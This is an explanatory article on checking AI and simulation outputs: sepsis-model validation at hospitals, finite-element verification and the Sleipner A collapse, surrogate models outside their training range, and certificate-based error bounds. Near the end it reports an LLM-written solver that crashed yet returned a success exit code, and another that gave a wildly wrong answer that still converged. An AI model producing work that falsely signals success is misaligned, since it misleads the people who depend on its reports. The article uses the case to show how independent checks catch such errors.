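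The comparison with Epic is not quite even. Valan's team included people from Duke, used past records and looked only at the first 36 hours of each visit. Sepsis is also easiest to predict in emergency departments. When Dutta and colleagues split version 2's results by location, the AUROC per prediction was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. False alarms also persisted in Ohio, where the PPV was 16% to 24% at the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, according to the study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*.

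### Why accuracy changes from place to place

A model can learn to rely on a feature that correlates with the answer in its training data but has little to do with the disease, a problem called shortcut learning. The best-known examples come from chest X-rays. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from two other sources. The networks could also identify an image's source almost perfectly. A network could therefore score well on a mixed set of images by recognising Mount Sinai's and raising the probability of pneumonia for all of them. In three of five comparisons, the networks were less accurate on images from outside hospitals.

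Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found a similar problem in 2021 with networks that seemed to detect COVID-19. Developers had taken the positive and negative images from different collections, and the networks relied partly on differences between the collections, such as the lettering that technicians place at the edge of an image. An ordinary test set does not expose this kind of shortcut because it comes from the same sources as the training data, so the shortcut works there too. Epic's use of antibiotic orders in version 1 was a comparable fault, because the orders are associated with sepsis but give the doctor no new information.

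Accuracy can fall substantially in a new hospital even when the system has no identifiable shortcut. Researchers trained a sepsis network on intensive-care records from a large American database. Its AUROC was 0.84 on held-out records from that database and 0.67 on 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin. Patients, treatments and record-keeping all differ between the two places, and the drop in AUROC alone isn't enough to tell which difference was responsible.

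A model can also perform well overall but poorly for one group of patients. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described a network for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who did not. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the network did best on patients whose doctors had already made the diagnosis. The original test results could not show this because the labels did not record the drains.

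Version 2 of the sepsis model has a milder weakness of this kind. Dutta and colleagues' overall AUROC of 0.89 covered everyone who came to the hospitals. Two-thirds of them went home from the emergency department, and a patient with, say, a sprained ankle is easy to rank below one with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.75 for people admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. At Tufts, the model wrongly flagged about a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis. In the youngest adults, it rarely gave a false alarm but caught only 35% of the cases. Neither Tuttle and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues found a large gap in performance between races or between men and women beyond what differences in sepsis rates would explain.

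Accuracy can also change over time within a single hospital, which researchers call drift. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alarms. Drift can also come from the model itself. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of Sepsis Watch at Duke, warns that an alert may lead doctors to treat a patient who then never develops sepsis. If prompt treatment prevented the sepsis, the record will still show a false alarm, and a later model trained on that record will learn not to flag such patients.

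### Running a silent trial

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals, at a minimum, to run a model silently before they use it, so that it scores real patients as they arrive but nobody treating them sees the scores. Dutta and colleagues did this with version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine Boston-area hospitals, and their trial is a good guide to the steps.

Staff first matched each input that Epic had specified to the corresponding item in their own records, then retrained the model on about 250,000 visits from the first five months of 2023. Epic recommends at least 35,000. From March to August 2024, the model scored each adult in the hospitals every 15 minutes, and the team did not change its settings during that time. None of the 198,494 visits in the trial was in the training data.

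Hiding a model's scores from staff during a test keeps the scores from affecting the results. The usual research definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, it can help the patient meet the definition, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, since staff at all four sites could see the alerts. They think the effect was small because sepsis rates did not change after the switch to version 2, but they would have preferred to test both versions with the alerts hidden.

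The next step is to decide what counts as a correct prediction. Dutta and colleagues tried three official definitions of sepsis on the same patients. A definition common in research gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. The one that Medicare uses to judge hospitals gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94, and one for national disease surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85. The team read 35 patients' records to check that its computer queries identified the right people. It also repeated the Michigan check on scores from before treatment. With the research definition, the AUROC stayed high for scores from before the first antibiotics or blood culture, but fell to 0.75 for scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis.

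The hospital then uses its own results to set the alert threshold. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity. At that threshold the model caught 82% of cases, but it flagged 21% of all visits, and 11% of the flagged visits were true cases. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the best balance was at 18, where the model caught 69% of cases and about 20% of the flagged visits were true cases.

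The right threshold also depends on how many alerts the staff can handle. At the busiest Ohio department in the Sepsis Watch study, a low threshold would have caught nearly every case but produced 147 alerts a day, about 47 for each true one. A higher threshold cut this to 29 a day and still caught 84% of cases. Valan and colleagues want front-line clinicians to take part in the silent trial so they can judge whether the flagged patients are worth reviewing.

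Hospitals need to test a system locally even if it has a high AUROC. Epic's opioid risk score had an AUROC of about 0.82 in three large health systems, but it marked as high-risk only 185 of the 2,362 patients who later overdosed or were diagnosed with opioid use disorder.

After setting a threshold, the hospital repeats the analysis for different ages, sexes, races, wards and routes of admission. One group may need a separate threshold, or the hospital may find that it should not use the model for that group at all. Monitoring continues after the alerts go live. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each week of their trial and found no drift, though less than six months is a short time to look for it. Monitoring is also harder after launch because the alerts affect treatment, which in turn affects the data.

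Since nobody acts on the scores, a silent trial can't show whether the alerts would help patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests Epic's sepsis model helps patients. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alerts began. But the study compared the periods before and after the launch and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led doctors to record more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even without better treatment.

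### How many hospitals test their models

In 2025, 70% of American hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illnesses (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The latest detailed figures on testing are from 2024 and come from hospitals that use predictive models (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*).

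| Share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| For bias | 44% | 57% |
| After launch | not asked | 58% |

The trend is encouraging, but the survey probably overstates how well hospitals test their models. About half of those invited replied, usually through the head of information technology, and 15% of the hospitals using predictive models did not know whether anyone had tested them for accuracy. The answers also don't distinguish a six-month silent trial from a brief look at a few hundred records. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the question covered tests on data from the hospital or its health system. A small hospital could therefore answer yes because a large one in the same group had run a test, and the results from the four health systems suggest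 that such a test may not apply to the small hospital.

Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local testing, and would find it hardest to do well. The Boston trial included two critical access hospitals, which are remote hospitals with fewer than 25 beds. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, about 50 each. If a model catches 30 of 50 cases, its measured sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. The University of Michigan's 1,345 cases gave a narrower range of 57% to 62%. Each of the two small hospitals would need about twelve years to collect that many cases at its current rate.

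## How engineers check simulations, and what learned surrogates change

A hospital can measure a warning score's accuracy because new patients arrive every day. The builder of an offshore platform makes only one, and may not learn whether the design was strong enough until the platform is in use at sea. Engineers therefore put much of their effort into checking the calculation. Verification means checking whether the software solved the stated equations correctly. Validation, which in medicine means testing on patients, here means checking whether those equations describe reality.

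### How a simulation works

An engineer can size a simple steel beam by hand, but nobody can solve the equations exactly for a honeycomb of curved concrete walls, so engineers use finite-element analysis. They divide the structure into a mesh of small blocks, called elements, that join at corner points called nodes. The software assumes that each element deforms in some simple way, such as stretching evenly from one node to the next. The stiffness of the concrete then determines how much force it takes to move the nodes by a given amount. The forces at every node have to balance, which gives a few equations per node. The computer solves all the equations together to find how far each node moves, then calculates the stresses from those movements.

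A fluid simulation divides the space around an object into cells. In a steady flow, the mass and momentum entering each cell must balance what leaves it and any forces acting on it. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, simulated the air around a standard wing section with meshes of 240,000, 960,000 and 3.84 million cells. They used averaged equations that replace turbulent eddies with an approximate formula, because simulating every eddy would have taken far more computing.

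Both kinds of simulation are first-principles models, but their results can still be wrong because the mesh is too coarse, the software has a bug, someone entered the wrong load, or the formula for the material is poor.

### The usual checks

The easiest check is a hand calculation. In *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, recommends doing one before the computer analysis. Force balance determines some quantities exactly, regardless of the mesh, such as the total upward push from a bridge's supports. Other quantities depend on the parts' relative flexibility, and for these a hand calculation may give only an estimate or a limit.

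Engineers also run the software on test problems whose exact answers they know from theory. These tests expose bugs and show how fine a mesh has to be. NAFEMS tested a beam under uniform pressure, using a common method of working out the bending moment from the calculated stresses. A coarse mesh gave 0.087 newton-metres instead of the correct 0.260, and the error fell below 5% only with 32 elements along each edge.

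When no exact answer exists, engineers refine the mesh and watch how the result changes. Suppose an engineer halves the element size twice and gets a peak stress of 84 megapascals, then 96, then 99. The first refinement changed the answer by 12 and the second by 3, so each halving cuts the change to a quarter. If the pattern continues, the remaining changes will be 0.75, 0.19 and so on, which add up to 1, and the result will settle at about 100. The grid convergence index multiplies this remaining change by a safety factor:

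GCI = *F* × |*f*₂ − *f*₁| ÷ (*r*ᵖ − 1)

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the results on the finest and middle meshes, and *r* is the refinement ratio, which is 2. The order of accuracy, *p*, measures how fast the changes between results shrink, and is also 2 in this example because 12 ÷ 3 = 2². Kirsch and colleagues set the safety factor *F* at 1.25 if *p* is close to its theoretical value and at 3 if it is not. The engineer would therefore report 99 ± 1.25. If the three results had been 84, 96 and 102, the second change would have been half the first, and *p* would have been 1. With a theoretical order of 2, *F* would rise to 3 and the margin to ±18, a sign that the mesh is still too coarse.

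Engineers need to compare a simulation with an experiment to find out whether its equations are wrong, because a mesh study can't show that. Suppose a simulation gives a wing a lift coefficient of 0.66 and a wind tunnel gives 0.64. If the mesh contributes an uncertainty of 0.003 and the measurement 0.004, engineers following a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers combine them as √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005. The two results differ by 0.02, so the error in the physics lies between about 0.015 and 0.025, provided the engineers also know the inputs, such as the air speed, precisely.

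Finally, an engineer from outside the team reviews the work. The value of this review depends on whether the engineer recalculates anything or only reads the team's documents.

### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, contractors were lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a Norwegian fjord to fit its deck. The base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 large hollow cells. Between the cells were 32 narrow triangular shafts called tricells, which were open at the top and full of seawater. According to *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000), a tricell wall gave way under about 65 metres of water, and the sea rushed into the adjacent drill shaft. All 22 people aboard escaped, but the base sank within 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. The total loss was about $700 million.

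The designers had modelled the platform with 23,000 finite elements. OGJ's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports the findings of Statoil, the Norwegian oil company operating the project. In the area that failed, the analysis had given shear forces, which push neighbouring slices of a wall past each other, at only 53% of their correct values. Later accounts put the figure between 53% and 57%.

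A short hand calculation using only force balance gives the right figure. NAFEMS's simplified version treats the wall as a beam 5 metres long with water pressing evenly on one side. Under 65 metres of water, the pressure is about 640 kilonewtons per square metre, so each metre of the wall's height carries 5 × 640 = 3,200 kilonewtons. Each end takes half of that, or 1,600 kilonewtons.

The computer analysis went wrong because shear is zero in the middle of such a wall and greatest at its ends. Such software calculates stresses at points inside each element. With only a few elements along the wall, the last of these points lies well short of the end, so its value is too low for the end unless the engineer extrapolates. Skewed elements increase the error. When NAFEMS tried a mesh of distorted elements like the designers', the calculated shear was off by 48% at the last point and by 62% as an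 estimate for the end of the wall.

A hand calculation would therefore have exposed the mistake in the analysis, but it might not have saved the platform. The wall needed to withstand 105 metres of water to have the intended safety margin. Collins and colleagues found that the strength formula in the Norwegian design code predicted failure at 120 metres, so the wall could have met the code even with the correct forces. Statoil's investigators also concluded that correct forces alone would not have led to a sound joint. A load test on a full-scale section would probably have revealed both problems, and investigators ran such tests after the accident. The design firm also hired Collins and Vecchio to study the failure, and their more detailed computer model of the concrete predicted failure at 62 metres on its first run.

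According to *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), the project's independent reviewers at the engineering firm Veritec received only the documents that Statoil selected. Veritec still raised concerns about irregular elements. Two consultants then had some of them corrected but left the tricell elements, whose corners were 13 and 26 degrees away from square. A handbook accepted deviations of up to 45 degrees, and the designers of an earlier platform had used similar elements elsewhere in the structure. The team had also shortened the tricell walls by filling in the corners. This cut the number of elements along each wall from six to four, which nobody expected to affect accuracy.

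Wackers concludes that there was "no error", because each decision was reasonable by the standards of the time and looks wrong only in hindsight. The argument is persuasive about the skewed elements, which no rule prohibited, but less so about the missing hand calculation, since engineers had designed the first platforms of this type by hand in the 1970s. After the accident, they designed Sleipner's replacement by hand too, because they could not wait for corrected software.

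The designers had planned to check important places by hand. Their software tested several thousand locations under several hundred load combinations and listed the critical ones for engineers to examine. Because the software underestimated the force on the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, it left the ends of those walls off the list.

### How engineers build a surrogate

A single simulation can take hours, and a designer may want to compare thousands of shapes. A surrogate model is a fast learned model that imitates the slower simulation. To build one, engineers choose which inputs may vary, such as thickness or speed, run the full simulation for a sample of combinations, and train a model to reproduce the results. Giacomini and Díez explain in *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (2026) that the number of combinations grows exponentially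 with the number of inputs. Testing ten values for each of six inputs would take a million simulations, so the sample usually has to be sparse.

Kirsch and colleagues trained a small surrogate in less than 20 seconds. It estimates a wing's lift and drag coefficients from the wing's angle and the Reynolds number, which combines the wing's size with the speed and viscosity of the air. The researchers limited the training data to angles between −10 and 10 degrees, partly because at steeper angles the air begins to separate from the wing and some of the simulations failed to reach a stable answer. The data therefore include no stalls, in which a wing loses much of its lift. For a wing at 18 degrees, the surrogate would still return coefficients, with no sign that they might be unreliable.

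### Which checks survive

Hand calculations check outputs, so they work as well on a surrogate as on a simulation. If a surrogate had produced the shear in Sleipner's walls, engineers could still have checked it against half the water load. But an engineer can check less when a surrogate returns only a peak stress than when a simulation reports the forces at every node.

Test problems are much less informative about a learned surrogate than about finite-element software. Every finite-element analysis of a given kind uses the same equations and code, so a correct answer for a standard beam is some evidence that the answer for a new bracket will also be correct. A surrogate does not solve those equations for each new case, so a correct answer is evidence mainly about similar cases.

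Surrogates have no equivalent of mesh refinement. Engineers can refine the meshes of the simulations in the training data, as Kirsch and colleagues did, but the surrogate's own error does not shrink in a regular pattern that they could extrapolate. Engineers can also train the surrogate several times and measure how much the answers differ. Kirsch and colleagues did this 100 times and added the variation as a further term in the uncertainty formula. If that term were 0.012 in the earlier lift example, the combined uncertainty would rise from 0.005 to √(0.005² + 0.012²) = 0.013. However, networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, which this measure would not detect.

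Engineers can still check a surrogate against experiments, but only where measurements exist. For the wing, Kirsch, Fathi and Rider (2024) found in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction* that the surrogate imitated the simulation well enough to closely reproduce its errors.

An independent reviewer can still examine the training data and rerun selected cases, but has no written record of the model's assumptions about new shapes to check.

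### Errors outside the training range

Developers usually test a surrogate on simulations drawn from the same range as the training data. In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to see how much such tests reveal about performance on new designs. It covers four industrial problems, including hot rolling, in which rollers squeeze a metal slab thinner. The researchers trained networks on one part of the range of the main design parameter and tested them on another. The table gives the average error before any special adjustment.

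| Problem | Network type | Error inside the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | GraphSAGE | 0.025 | 0.262 |
| Hot rolling | PointNet | 0.035 | 0.305 |
| Hot rolling | Transolver | 0.028 | 0.939 |
| Sheet metal forming | Transolver | 0.067 | 0.072 |
| Electric motor | Transolver | 0.059 | 0.057 |

GraphSAGE and Transolver were almost equally accurate on hot rolling inside the training range, but outside it Transolver's error was more than three times as large. Yet Transolver lost almost no accuracy outside the training range on sheet metal forming or the motor. Surrogates can therefore work beyond their training range, but their test-set accuracy does not show when they will. Setinek and colleagues found that error increased more outside the training range when the true results of the new cases differed more from those in the training data. But measuring that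 difference requires running the full simulations that the surrogate was supposed to replace.

Checking whether the outputs obey physical relationships did not reveal the problem either. One test in hot rolling checked whether a network's prediction of overall stress was consistent with its predictions of the separate stress components. GraphSAGE's average error grew tenfold outside the training range, but its score on this test stayed the same because its wrong predictions were still consistent with one another.

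Some methods adapt a surrogate to new conditions using only descriptions of the new designs, without simulating them. These methods reduced the average error on all four problems, but the average can mislead. On sheet metal forming, the best method cut Transolver's average error from 0.072 to 0.055 but roughly quadrupled its error in the stress across the middle of the sheet, which is the quantity engineers look at. Other methods use a few new simulations. In *Learnable Composition for Neural Operators*, Chen, Zhang and Deng (2026) trained a network on small pieces of a porous material, then trained it on 16 full simulations to combine the pieces into larger blocks. Its errors on the larger blocks were 36% to 56% lower than those of comparable networks that processed each block whole.

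Weather forecasting provides a test of learned models on rare and dangerous events. AI weather models learn from reconstructions of past weather, which scientists make by combining observations with a physics model. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of one such model, FourCastNet, with and without the strongest cyclones (categories 3 to 5). All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones from any ocean basin could not forecast category 5 storms accurately. Versions that lacked strong cyclones from just one basin did better on such storms in that basin, apparently because they had learned from storms in other basins.

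Newer models forecast cyclones much better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared them with the leading European physics-based forecasts. The AI model FGN forecast the storm's position more accurately for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. It still underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based forecasts stayed within 10% of the reference values. Part of this error may come from the training data, since the main historical reconstruction also underestimates the strongest winds. These results don't contradict the 2025 experiment, because the newer models were trained with the strong storms left in.

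### How much faster surrogates are

Developers offer surrogates mainly for their speed, and many have exaggerated it. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method on fluid problems. They judged that 60 (79%) had used a weak comparison, such as an inefficient method or a simulation far more precise than the surrogate. Suppose a surrogate gives an answer within 5% in one second, and a simulation on a coarse mesh also comes within 5% but takes ten seconds. The surrogate is ten times faster, but it would appear 3,600 times faster if compared with a fine-mesh simulation that takes an hour.

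Johannes Brandstetter, later one of the researchers behind SIMSHIFT, responded in 2025 with a call for better benchmarks. Some recent comparisons are more careful. Chen and colleagues report that their method was 2.3 to 4.9 times as fast as a slightly more accurate one, a much more modest claim than many earlier ones. Because both methods are learned, an engineer would still want a comparison with a good conventional solver. Surrogates also need training data. The hot-rolling data in SIMSHIFT took 5,000 simulations, so anyone comparing only a few hundred designs would do better to simulate them directly.

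### Frameworks for judging credibility

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, published the Predictive Capability Maturity Model in 2007. Engineers use this framework to rate a simulation on six aspects: how faithfully it represents the geometry, how good its physics is, whether the code is correct, how large the numerical error is, how well the results match experiments, and how thoroughly the team has measured uncertainty. A low rating shows where the evidence is weak, even if the results look plausible.

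Kirsch and colleagues applied a version of the framework adapted for machine learning. It replaces the assessment of geometry with a check of whether the training data represent the cases of interest, and the assessment of physics with a check of whether the training accounts for known physical behaviour. They also wrote a datasheet recording the data's origin and limits. For the wing surrogate, the datasheet could include a warning about angles above 10 degrees. The framework organises the evidence but does not specify how much is enough, and Kirsch and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the field had no established best practice for surrogates.

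For each analysis, NAFEMS advises engineers to estimate the answer by hand, try the chosen type of element on a test problem, refine the mesh, and extract the forces by a method that satisfies force balance. This procedure was written for finite elements, and only the hand estimate applies unchanged to a surrogate.

### Confirming the chosen design

Engineers commonly explore designs with the surrogate and then run the full simulation on the few they might build. The surrogate often overrates these designs, because a search for the highest score tends to pick the ones whose scores are too high. Running the full simulation reveals such errors before anyone builds the part. It does not catch faults in the simulation itself, so engineers still need the hand calculation and the experiment.

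The designs that the surrogate rejected also go unchecked. Suppose it screens 10,000 brackets, of which 100 are light and strong enough. It selects 80, and the full simulation confirms 60 of them. The engineer sees a success rate of 75%, which is the surrogate's positive predictive value, but can't tell from these results that it also rejected 40 good brackets, which makes its sensitivity only 60%. The engineer could simulate a random sample of the rejected designs, but only 40 of the 9,920 are good, so a sample of 300 would have about a 30% chance of containing none. It may be more useful to simulate rejected designs that scored just below the cut-off, or those for which several trained copies of the surrogate give conflicting predictions.

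Wrongly rejecting a bracket usually adds some weight or expense. The consequences are worse when engineers use a surrogate to search for dangerous conditions, such as which of 10,000 combinations of wind and waves would put the most stress on a platform. If they run the full simulation only on the combinations that the surrogate ranks highest, they will never simulate a dangerous one that it ranks low, just as the tricell walls were never on the list of places to check by hand.

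## Proving a single engineering result without trusting its source

Confirming a surrogate's answer with the full simulation means solving the whole problem again. Other answers, such as the factors of a large number, take far less work to check than to find. On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The job took ten days and the equivalent of about 30 years of work by one graphics processor, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Weis published both factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), and a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

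The previous record had lasted only 16 days, as Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, had set it by posting a 130-digit factor of RSA-260 online. He said almost nothing about his method except "good old paper and pencil", which may have been a joke, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* Anyone can check the factor with a single division, without knowing how he found it.

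Most answers do not prove themselves correct. Suppose a program reports that 9 is the largest whole number that divides both 252 and 198. Nine does divide both, so it passes the obvious test, but 18 divides both too. A certificate is extra data, supplied with an answer, that lets a small independent program check the answer. A program that answers 18 could supply the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18 as its certificate. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side, and therefore 18, so no common divisor can be larger. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) uses this problem to introduce the idea. The checker can be so simple that a person can see it is correct. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) adds that a wrong answer goes unnoticed only if the checker also misses the flaw in its certificate.

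### Small mismatches and large errors

Engineering answers are rarely exact, so a checker has to judge how close an answer is. The natural test is to put the answer back into the equations and see how far it misses. This can mislead, as two equations are enough to show:

x + y = 2

x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The solution is x = 1 and y = 1. The values x = 2 and y = 0 satisfy the first equation exactly and the second to within 0.0001, yet each is off by 1. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 0.0001y = 0.0001, so an error in the second equation becomes an error in y that is 10,000 times larger. On a graph, the equations are two lines that almost coincide, so a point can be very close to both lines but far from where they cross.

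A simulation solves thousands or millions of equations together. If a proposed solution doesn't quite satisfy them, an engineer can't tell by inspection how far it is from the correct one. A useful check has to use the mismatch in the equations to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error in the solution.

### A voltage and a current that must agree

The engineer Konstantinos Dovelos built such a check for pulsed field ablation, a heart treatment in which a catheter kills small areas of muscle with a strong electric field. Developers simulate the field to compare catheters and choose voltages, predicting that tissue will die wherever the field exceeds a lethal threshold. *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (Dovelos, 2026) describes the method. In a companion paper, *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026), Dovelos tested the same checker on other people's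 software, programs written by large language models (LLMs, AI systems that produce text by predicting it) and neural surrogates.

In the true solution of the field equations, the voltage has the prescribed values on the electrodes, and the current it drives conserves charge, meaning as much current leaves any region as enters it. An approximate solver usually can't satisfy both conditions with one answer, but it can return a voltage field with exactly the right electrode values and a separate current field that conserves charge exactly. The checker uses Ohm's law to calculate the current that the voltage field would drive. If this matches the returned current field everywhere, the answer is exact. Otherwise, the checker measures the mismatch.

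A circuit with two resistors illustrates what can be learned from the mismatch. A 2-volt battery drives current through two 1-ohm resistors in series, so the true voltage between them is 1 volt and the true current is 1 amp. A poor solver might report a voltage of 1.2 volts at that point and a charge-conserving current of 1.3 amps. The reported voltage would drive 0.8 amps through one resistor and 1.2 amps through the other.

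- The squared errors of the voltage's currents add up to 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.
- The squared errors of the charge-conserving current add up to 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.
- The squared mismatches add up to (1.3 − 0.8)² + (1.3 − 1.2)² = 0.26, which is 0.08 + 0.18.

A checker that doesn't know the true answer can't calculate the 0.08 or the 0.18. But it can calculate the 0.26 from the solver's own output, and neither error total can be larger than that. The mathematicians William Prager and John Synge proved that this holds for whole fields:

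‖J − Jᵥ‖² + ‖J − F‖² = ‖Jᵥ − F‖²

Here *J* is the true current, *Jᵥ* is the current that the solver's voltage would drive, and *F* is the solver's charge-conserving current. The double bars mean the total difference between two currents, found by squaring the difference at each point, dividing by the conductivity there, adding up the results over the whole region and taking the square root. The equation is Pythagoras's theorem for a right-angled triangle whose short sides are the two errors and whose long side is the mismatch. All the points that form a right angle with the ends of a line lie on a circle with that line as its diameter. The true current therefore lies on a many-dimensional circle, called a hypercircle, with *Jᵥ* and *F* at opposite ends of a diameter. The midpoint between *Jᵥ* and *F* is the centre of the hypercircle, so it differs from the true current by exactly half the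 mismatch.

The two fields also give lower and upper limits on the total resistance. Among all voltages with the right values at the ends, the true one dissipates the least power. The solver's voltage dissipates 0.8² + 1.2² = 2.08 watts, so the resistance must be at least 2² ÷ 2.08 = 1.92 ohms. The charge-conserving current dissipates 3.38 watts, and dividing by 1.3² gives an upper limit of 2 ohms, which is the exact resistance of this simple circuit.

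For a catheter electrode 3 millimetres long and touching the heart muscle, the checker proved that the impedance (the overall resistance to the current) lies between 93.9502742 and 93.9502758 ohms. It also divided the tissue into rings a quarter of a millimetre wide and classified each as proven lethal, proven spared or undecided. At 1,000 volts, with a threshold of 700 volts per centimetre, the lesion is between 3.50 and 3.75 millimetres deep for every ratio of blood to tissue conductivity from 1.7 to 3.75. The classification uses the average field in each ring, so a "proven spared" ring may still contain points above the threshold. Dovelos warns that protecting nearby tissue would need a stricter bound.

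The checker tracks its own rounding errors and never runs the solver. A fast version took 1.1 seconds to check a solution that had taken 9.5 seconds to compute.

### Bugs that a mesh study misses

A mesh study, in which engineers refine the grid and check that the answer settles, shows that a program's results converge. It can't show that the program is solving the right equations, because it compares the program's results only with each other. Dovelos tested this by putting five one-line bugs, one at a time, into a correct program for calculating an impedance whose correct value is 93.95 ohms. The results converged in every case, so all five buggy versions would have passed a mesh study.

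| Bug | Impedance reported (ohms) | Certificate check |
|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | Rejected |
| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 | Rejected |
| Tissue and blood conductivities swapped | 136.7 | Refuted: must be 88.62 to 93.98 |
| Factor for the circular geometry missing | 0.393 | Refuted: must be 40.34 to 93.98 |
| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 | Refuted: must be 93.90 to 93.98 |

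"Rejected" means the voltage field broke the written specification, for example by having the wrong value at a boundary. "Refuted" means the reported impedance fell outside the guaranteed range. The insulated boundary was the hardest bug to catch, since it changed the answer by only 0.2%. A rough hand estimate would have exposed the 0.393 but, according to Dovelos, missed the other four.

These programs returned only a voltage field, so Dovelos used a separate program, called an adapter, to work out a suitable current. Nobody has to trust the adapter, because a poor current only makes the range wider. But running it takes about as long as solving the problem once, so checking loses much of its advantage over solving unless the solver supplies both fields itself.

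Dovelos also asked LLMs to write three solvers from the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 produced a correct 88-line program, and the checker certified its impedance to within 0.1%. One of two programs from Qwen 3.8, a smaller open model, crashed but still returned the exit code for a successful run. The other never solved the equation. It set the electrode to the right voltage and left almost everything else at zero, which gave an impedance about 1.5 million times too small. Its results still converged smoothly as the grid became finer. The checker could only bound the true value between 0.00006 and 93.98 ohms, so it marked the reported figure as unsupported. Three programs are far too few to show how often LLMs write correct solvers, but the example shows that smooth convergence is weak evidence that a program nobody has read is correct.

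### Certified predictions from neural networks

A certificate gives a guaranteed error bound on each new surrogate prediction, which none of the usual engineering checks do. Dovelos trained two small networks to predict how to combine a few patterns taken from full solutions. One network received only the conductivity ratio, and the other also received the length of the electrode. Any combination of the patterns keeps the electrode voltages correct and conserves charge, so the checker could take the predictions without an adapter.

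For comparison, Dovelos calculated 90% conformal intervals, which are error margins set from a surrogate's mistakes on earlier cases.

| | Inside the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 18 | 14 |
| Certified range contained the true impedance | 18 | 14 |
| Width of the certified range | At most 0.0021% | 0.3% to 25% |
| 90% conformal interval contained the true impedance | 17 | 0 |

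The conformal intervals failed outside the training range because they depend on new cases resembling the old ones. Errors there were at least nine times larger than the intervals allowed. The certified ranges were wider than necessary, since the largest actual error was 2.8%. But an engineer who saw a range of 25% would know not to rely on that prediction.

The one-input network could also output the impedance directly, but that number was off by up to 0.9% inside the training range and by 19% to 140% outside it, and the checker refuted it in all 12 tests. The impedance calculated from the same network's fields was far more accurate. A surrogate that returns only a single number also gives the engineer less to check.

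Certification also removes much of the surrogate's speed advantage. A prediction takes about a millisecond, and checking it takes about a second. The surrogate alone is thousands of times faster than the full solution, but with the check it is only several times faster.

Fourier neural operators, a popular type of network, did much worse; here they predicted the value at every grid point separately. On one test inside the training range, the typical error was only 0.36 millivolts in a field of 1 volt. Yet the impedance calculated from the predicted voltages was 98% to 99% too low, and the certified ranges were more than 1,000 times as wide as the impedance itself. The grid contains cells about a nanometre thick near the corners of the electrode, so a voltage error that differs by 0.1 millivolts between the two sides of such a cell creates a false electric field of 100,000 volts per metre.

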